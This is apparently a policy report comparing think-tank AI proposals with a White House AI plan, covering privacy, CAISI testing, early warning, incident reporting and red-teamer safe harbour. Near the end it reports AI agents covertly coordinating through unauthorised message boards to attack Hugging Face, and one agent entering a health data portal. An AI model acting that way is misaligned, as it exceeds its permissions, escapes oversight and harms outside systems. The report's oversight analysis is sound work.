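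In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed to senators that the bureau buys commercial data, according to FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton saw no problem with this because anyone else can buy the data too. Privacy advocates replied that other buyers cannot send armed agents to someone's door. Members of both parties have introduced a bill that would require a warrant for such purchases.

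The FAS proposal would not have resolved this dispute, because a broker could pass every security check and still sell the FBI information that agents would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Official approval might even make the purchases look more respectable. But vetting would create a record of what brokers sell to the government, and few such records exist. Intelligence agencies did not report on their purchases until September 2026, and Sherman (2026) argued in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should make law enforcement agencies disclose theirs. A congressional report has also raised the idea of vetting brokers again, according to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP and the Data Broker Loophole*.

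### Sharing data without exposing people

Agencies also hold valuable data that they cannot simply publish. FAS wanted them to make more use of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data while revealing less about the individuals in it. The best-known example is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results.

Suppose a clinic reports that 40 of its patients have a certain disease, and one of them is Ana. Someone who knows which of the other patients have it can count 39 cases and conclude that Ana is the fortieth. To prevent this, the clinic can add a random amount to the total before publishing it, and might report 42 instead. If it uses a standard type of noise with an average error of two patients, any given result is at most 1.65 times as likely if Ana has the disease as if she doesn't. A snooper who first thought there was a 50% chance that she had it could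 then become at most about 62% sure.

The noise that protects patients also makes the counts less accurate. An error of two hardly matters in a count of 40,000, but it can make a count of four useless. Each additional statistic about the same patients also reveals a little more about them, so the clinic has to limit how many it publishes. Choosing the right amount of noise takes expertise that few agencies have, although the Census Bureau already uses the method.

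FAS proposed a Responsible Data Sharing Corps to advise agencies on sharing data, and a NIST guide to help them choose a suitable technique. OMB would require agencies to follow the guide when they share data and to report on the techniques they used. A fellowship would bring in specialists from universities and companies.

The White House instead wanted the National Science Foundation and DOE to create secure computing environments where approved users could apply AI to restricted federal data. An online portal would help the public and agencies find such projects. These measures control who can see the raw records, but a published statistic, or an AI model trained on the records, could still reveal something about a person. Differential privacy limits that risk. The FAS proposal counts as *taken up in part*, because the plan is meant to open up data safely but doesn't include the corps,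 the guide or the reporting.

Hospitals and insurers keep health records in systems that often cannot exchange data. FAS separately recommended that NIST lead several agencies in writing common rules for making these records anonymous, sharing them securely and giving outsiders access. FAS warned that Britain, Australia and Finland were already building central systems for sharing health data.

The rules would have been difficult to write. The Federation of American Scientists' own collection of memos included a warning that widely used methods of anonymising data no longer protect privacy in the age of AI. A standard that only made those methods uniform would leave every hospital that followed it with the same weakness.

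The plan does not include this proposal. Its closest action is for NIST to bring together experts in fields such as healthcare to develop national standards for AI systems. Those standards might help a hospital judge whether a diagnostic tool works, but not decide how to share the records needed to build one. The need for the proposal remains. Insurance Journal's *Health Department Unveils Strategy to Expand its Adoption of AI Tech* (2025) reported that HHS's December strategy suggested the department might use AI to analyse patient data, and raised questions about how it would protect that data.

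### More teachers

FAS's last and most ambitious proposal called for 100,000 more teaching graduates every year, both to relieve a teacher shortage and to prepare students for work with AI. OSTP would coordinate the effort, which would include a public competition to find better ways to recruit and keep teachers, updated courses at colleges of education, and an expansion of existing federal scholarships to cover AI and data science.

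FAS relied heavily on existing grants, which made the proposal easier for a president to adopt without Congress. But the submission contains no estimate of what 100,000 extra graduates would cost or how many of them existing grants could support. More graduates would also do little to ease the teacher shortage if they soon left for other jobs, so the work on keeping teachers may matter more than the number of graduates.

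In the plan, the White House told the education, labour and commerce departments and the National Science Foundation to make AI skills a priority in relevant education and training funds. It also cited an order Trump had already signed in April 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*. This covers part of the FAS proposal, to make AI a priority in federal education grants, so the proposal counts as *taken up in part*. The plan has no target for new teachers and no recruitment campaign. Most of its training measures are for workers, including those who lose their jobs to AI, and will do little to help schools that cannot find maths teachers.

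## What did FAS propose for security and safety, and what did the plan adopt?

The White House kept the AI Safety Institute, the institution FAS most wanted to protect, and gave it a large share of the plan's security work. The White House also adopted parts of four other FAS recommendations: an early warning system for dangerous capabilities, tests of AI's biological abilities, a hub for incident reports, and research on detecting fake media. The plan has nothing similar to the legal protection FAS wanted for outside researchers who test AI models.

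Three of the six proposals would have helped the government hear from outsiders such as developers, users and independent researchers. The White House relied more on tests run by its own experts.

### From safety institute to standards centre

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of NIST, tested advanced models and worked with companies on standards. It dated from the Biden administration, so its survival was in doubt when FAS asked the White House to make it a pillar of AI policy.

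In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and refocused it on national security and American competitiveness. The plan came out the following month, and more than a dozen actions in the text that AGORA reproduces involve CAISI. The centre leads tests of whether advanced American models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It checks foreign models for backdoors, and Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also advises other agencies on running their own tests.

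The FAS proposal counts as *taken up* because the plan makes AISI, renamed CAISI, central to federal AI policy. But FAS had also valued AISI for protecting consumers, and few of CAISI's new duties concern consumers.

CAISI also had little money for so much work. The FAS memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put CAISI's mid-2025 budget at $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The memo, by one of FAS's AI safety fellows, proposed a larger "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Its director could take urgent warnings straight to the president.

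CAISI+ would also have its own secure computers. Some tests require a full copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which a foreign government might try to steal. The memo cited an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for testing, compared with 16,000 for training one of Meta's Llama models. Protecting the computers from foreign spies would be the hard part, so the fellow wanted planning to start immediately.

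In October 2026, CAISI still did not have the larger budget, and FAS doubted that the center had enough staff to test models as quickly as the government now wanted.

### Warning the government before release

A developer may discover only after training a model that it can do something dangerous. FAS wanted a set procedure for that moment. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee had designed one for Congress in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, which gives this example:

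1. A company testing a new model finds that it can break into simulated computer systems by itself.
2. The company reports this confidentially to a government clearinghouse.
3. The clearinghouse sends the report to the agency responsible for that kind of threat, in this case the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
4. CISA confirms that some older systems are vulnerable. It then arranges for the developer and infrastructure operators to use the same model to find the weaknesses and fix them before an attacker does.

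The last step is possible because the capability is dual-use, meaning it can help defenders as well as attackers. Other agencies would lead similar working groups on biological weapons, nuclear weapons and loss of control over AI. The memo estimated that the clearinghouse would cost $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies.

The idea came from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw often tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) sets out a longer version. Repair is harder with AI because a software maker can patch one flaw, but a model that is good at finding flaws threatens every system that has them, so many more people need time to prepare.

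The plan has CAISI test advanced models in partnership with their developers, but it includes no clearinghouse or working groups, so the proposal counts as *taken up in part*. Testing is valuable, but officials can only test for dangers they have thought of, and a developer who works with a model every day may discover others.

Companies might decide not to report because they fear leaking trade secrets or inviting regulation. Kraprayoon and his co-authors wanted to exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests, protect companies from some legal liability, and have Congress make reporting compulsory for developers of the largest models. FAS dropped the compulsory reporting from its submission to the White House, which left companies with less to fear from reporting but little reason to do it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expected existing commitments to voluntary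 sharing between AI companies and the government to become less adequate as companies had more to lose from openness (CNAS 2025).

Kraprayoon and his co-authors also conceded that the models of the time posed no immediate concern, but they wanted a small system in place as a "fire alarm". By April 2026, their hypothetical example had become real. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and then limited its release.

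### The June 2026 order

Trump created part of an early warning system in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, security agencies must write classified tests of AI's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer, which can refuse, for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", a first group of users meant to include firms that run critical infrastructure.

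This could give defenders the head start FAS wanted, but only against cyberattacks. A company that discovered a biological danger would still need somewhere to report it. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a column in the Oman Observer, proposed a weekly council where AI companies and intelligence officials would discuss incidents, near misses and new capabilities. This is closer to the FAS working groups.

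On 9 October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a critique of the order, *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*. Its main objection was that the NSA both helps write the tests and decides which models exceed the threshold. If the tests are wrong, no outside expert can notice, so a harmless model might be delayed or a dangerous one released without safeguards. Developers cannot see the classified tests either, so they have little way of knowing whether the NSA treats them all alike, and may decide not to take part.

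FAS proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and report to the NSA, which would keep the final decision. The centres already do classified work and do not depend on AI companies for income, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. FAS admitted that they were "not perfectly insulated" but considered them an improvement on having one agency both design the tests and judge the results. It estimated that the proposal would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year.

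It also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to the best models is a commercial advantage, and without public criteria, that access could go to the firms with the best connections.

### Biological threats

FAS wanted DOE and the Department of Homeland Security to test whether AI tools for biological research could help someone cause serious harm, for example by identifying mutations that would help a virus evade a vaccine. The two departments would write specialised tests, run them in a closed "sandbox" at DOE and share the results with intelligence analysts.

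Such design tools might help an expert make something new, whereas a general chatbot might guide a beginner through a known procedure. A test written for one could therefore easily miss the danger in the other.

The White House assigned CAISI to lead biological testing in collaboration with national security agencies and research institutions. This proposal counts as *taken up in part* because the plan has no separate programme for biological tools, no DOE sandbox and no promise of sustained funding.

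But the plan adds a safeguard that FAS's recommendation did not include. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen usually still has to obtain its DNA, often from a company that makes it to order. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen the sequences ordered and verify their customers. It also wanted the government to enforce this rather than take institutions at their word, and wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

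Screening works whichever AI model a person used, including one the government never tested. But the rule would not cover a private buyer with no federal funding, and a supplier that looks for known pathogens could miss an unfamiliar design, so tests of the models are still useful.

A test on a computer can't show whether someone could carry out the work in a laboratory, but an uncertain result can still be useful. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 might help a beginner make a biological weapon, so it added safeguards.

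In 2026, FAS pointed to Stanford researchers who had used AI to help engineer viruses that kill bacteria. Such viruses could become useful medicines, but they also make testing AI design tools more urgent. The cyber tests under Order 14409 do not cover these tools. *Converging Risks*, which FAS wrote with the Future of Life Institute, recommended delaying wide access to capabilities that favour attackers and improving public health plans in case prevention fails.

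### Learning from accidents

FAS also proposed a voluntary national hub for reports of AI accidents, security breaches and near misses. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) used aviation as one of their models. NASA runs the confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots can report mistakes without going directly to their regulator. Croxton and colleagues likewise suggested NIST as the hub's host because it works with AI companies but does not regulate them. The submission also cited the FDA's system for collecting reports about medical products.

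The hub's forms would require as little information as possible, and people could reveal their identity only to its staff. Contributors who let the hub share an anonymous version of their report would get fuller access to everyone else's. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. Croxton and colleagues based the upper figure on a compulsory cyber reporting programme that received $73.9 million, but did not explain the calculation.

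In the plan, the White House concentrated on responding to emergencies. CISA would add AI to its instructions for handling cyber incidents, and NIST would help equip response teams. A new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center would share warnings about security threats among operators of critical infrastructure.

A document on NIST's website distinguishes incident response, which means containing a problem and recovering from it, from incident reporting, which means formally telling an authority that it happened. Suppose an AI system that sorts emergency patients fails at one hospital. A response team would get the hospital working again. A reporting hub might discover that six other hospitals had the same failure after the same software update, and warn the rest. The plan's new centre could do some of this for security threats, but it is not designed to collect reports of ordinary accidents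 from the public, so the FAS proposal counts as *taken up in part*.

A voluntary hub would be better at finding the causes of accidents than at measuring how common they are, because under-reporting would be a serious problem. Existing databases, run by the OECD and the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, rely mainly on news stories and probably miss most incidents. The hub should find more, but its staff would not know how many they were still missing. A rise in reports could mean that AI had become more dangerous or companies more honest, and a careful company that reported its incidents could look worse than a secretive one.

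Companies may also worry that a report will help someone sue them, a danger the policy analyst Adam Thierer raised in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. A representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit, replied that taking part could help a company in court by showing that it had acted responsibly. That is plausible for a company that learned from the reports and fixed its product, but less so for one that reported a fault and didn't fix it.

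Others have recommended compulsory reporting, including CSET in 2025, according to Mitchell's *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* (2025). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discussed roles for both compulsory and voluntary channels. It would make sense for the government to require reports of serious harm, which is difficult to hide, and invite reports of near misses, which it would otherwise struggle to detect.

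By autumn 2026 there were bigger incidents to learn from. FAS described how hundreds of OpenAI agents had used unauthorised message boards to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Another OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Australia's public health system. Both cases became widely known without a reporting hub, so a hub would mainly help catch smaller failures that never reach the news.

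### Protection for outside researchers

AI companies' terms of service often prohibit the kind of testing that would reveal a dangerous flaw. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) noted that researchers may not try to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. Those who do risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that this leaves much of this testing to companies' own staff and academics with connections to them.

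More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour, a promise that companies will not punish research done in good faith. FAS suggested two ways for the administration to provide one without Congress. OMB could require the promise in federal contracts for generative AI, which would put pressure on companies that wanted government business. The Justice Department could clarify that responsible testing does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

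The plan includes neither measure, so the proposal is *absent*. The closest action is the testing hackathon for academics, which could be useful but protects researchers only during an organised event. A safe harbour would also cover researchers whom neither the government nor the companies had invited.

Klyman and colleagues answered the objection that more testing might be dangerous by arguing that foreign adversaries will look for the flaws anyway, and that a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules. They went too far in saying that testing adds no risk, because a researcher who publishes a working attack too early can help criminals. A safe harbour could address that risk with rules on when to publish. A harder problem for a company is telling a researcher from a criminal when both ask its model about nerve gas. Registering researchers in advance might help, but it would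 exclude some of the outsiders the policy is meant to protect.

Traditional security researchers already have more protection. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges under the hacking law for good-faith security research. CyberScoop reported that in 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find software flaws, was trying to get AI companies to offer similar protection for AI safety research. Joining is voluntary, and several companies had told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government made them.

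### Detecting fake media

FAS wanted NIST to fund university research centres on detecting AI-generated images, audio and video, build a national database of examples, and run prize competitions. FAS argued in its full memo that technical tools were becoming more important because people were finding it harder to spot fakes unaided.

A shared database would let researchers train detectors and compare them on the same material. It would need constant additions, because a detector that recognises images from current generators may fail on images from newer ones. Prize competitions could help by rewarding teams whose detectors work on new examples.

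The White House focused on fake evidence in court. It asked NIST to consider turning an existing deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. The Justice Department would encourage agencies that hold hearings to explore a standard for suspected deepfakes. This counts as *taken up in part* because a benchmark would support better detection but the plan has no research centres, database or prizes.

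Courts are a sensible place to start because a fake recording could send an innocent person to prison. But they have time to examine evidence and call experts. One of the harms FAS had in mind was fraud against elderly people, and a grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson begging for money has no time to examine the recording and no expert to consult.

It is unclear how much further research would help. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* found that no single technique reliably protects people from unlabelled synthetic content, and that attackers can defeat even the strongest watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated material. FAS could answer that this is why the field needs more research. But the government would be unwise to rely on detection alone. Banks, for instance, could also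 delay unusual payments until they have checked with the customer.

### Later proposals on testing and security

FAS kept working on these problems while the White House was drafting the plan. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, by an FAS fellow, called for more research on unexpected AI abilities, secure hardware and the behaviour of many AI agents working together. It proposed a consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with companies supplying models and computing power and universities supplying researchers. It also proposed a fellowship for early-career scientists, which would cost about $40 million a year, including money for quick grants.

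The plan covers the first two subjects fairly well. It supports the science of evaluating models and calls for security standards for the data centres that run sensitive government AI. It includes no action specifically on groups of agents. The fellow had warned that agents might coordinate covertly beyond human oversight, as they did in the Hugging Face attack a year later.

*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs*, an FAS memo by another fellow, recommended that the Defense Department test AI models before buying them and keep testing them in use. The department would write its own benchmarks, which give different models the same tasks and score them in the same way, and store the results centrally. It would need its own because general benchmarks reveal little about how a model will cope with jammed communications or an enemy feeding it false data. The memo proposed adding $10 million to an existing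 $10 million budget for testing and research.

The tests would also cover how well people and AI work together. Testing the model alone would not show whether people trust it too little or too much. In a DARPA programme on air combat, expert pilots could override an AI flying an aircraft, and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A separate FAS memo on nuclear command systems warned that tired or hurried officers may trust a machine too much.

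The White House proposed a virtual proving ground where the Defense Department could try out AI and autonomous systems, and told NIST to help agencies design their own evaluations. The fellow's main request was that the department be required to test a model before signing a contract, but the White House did not require this.
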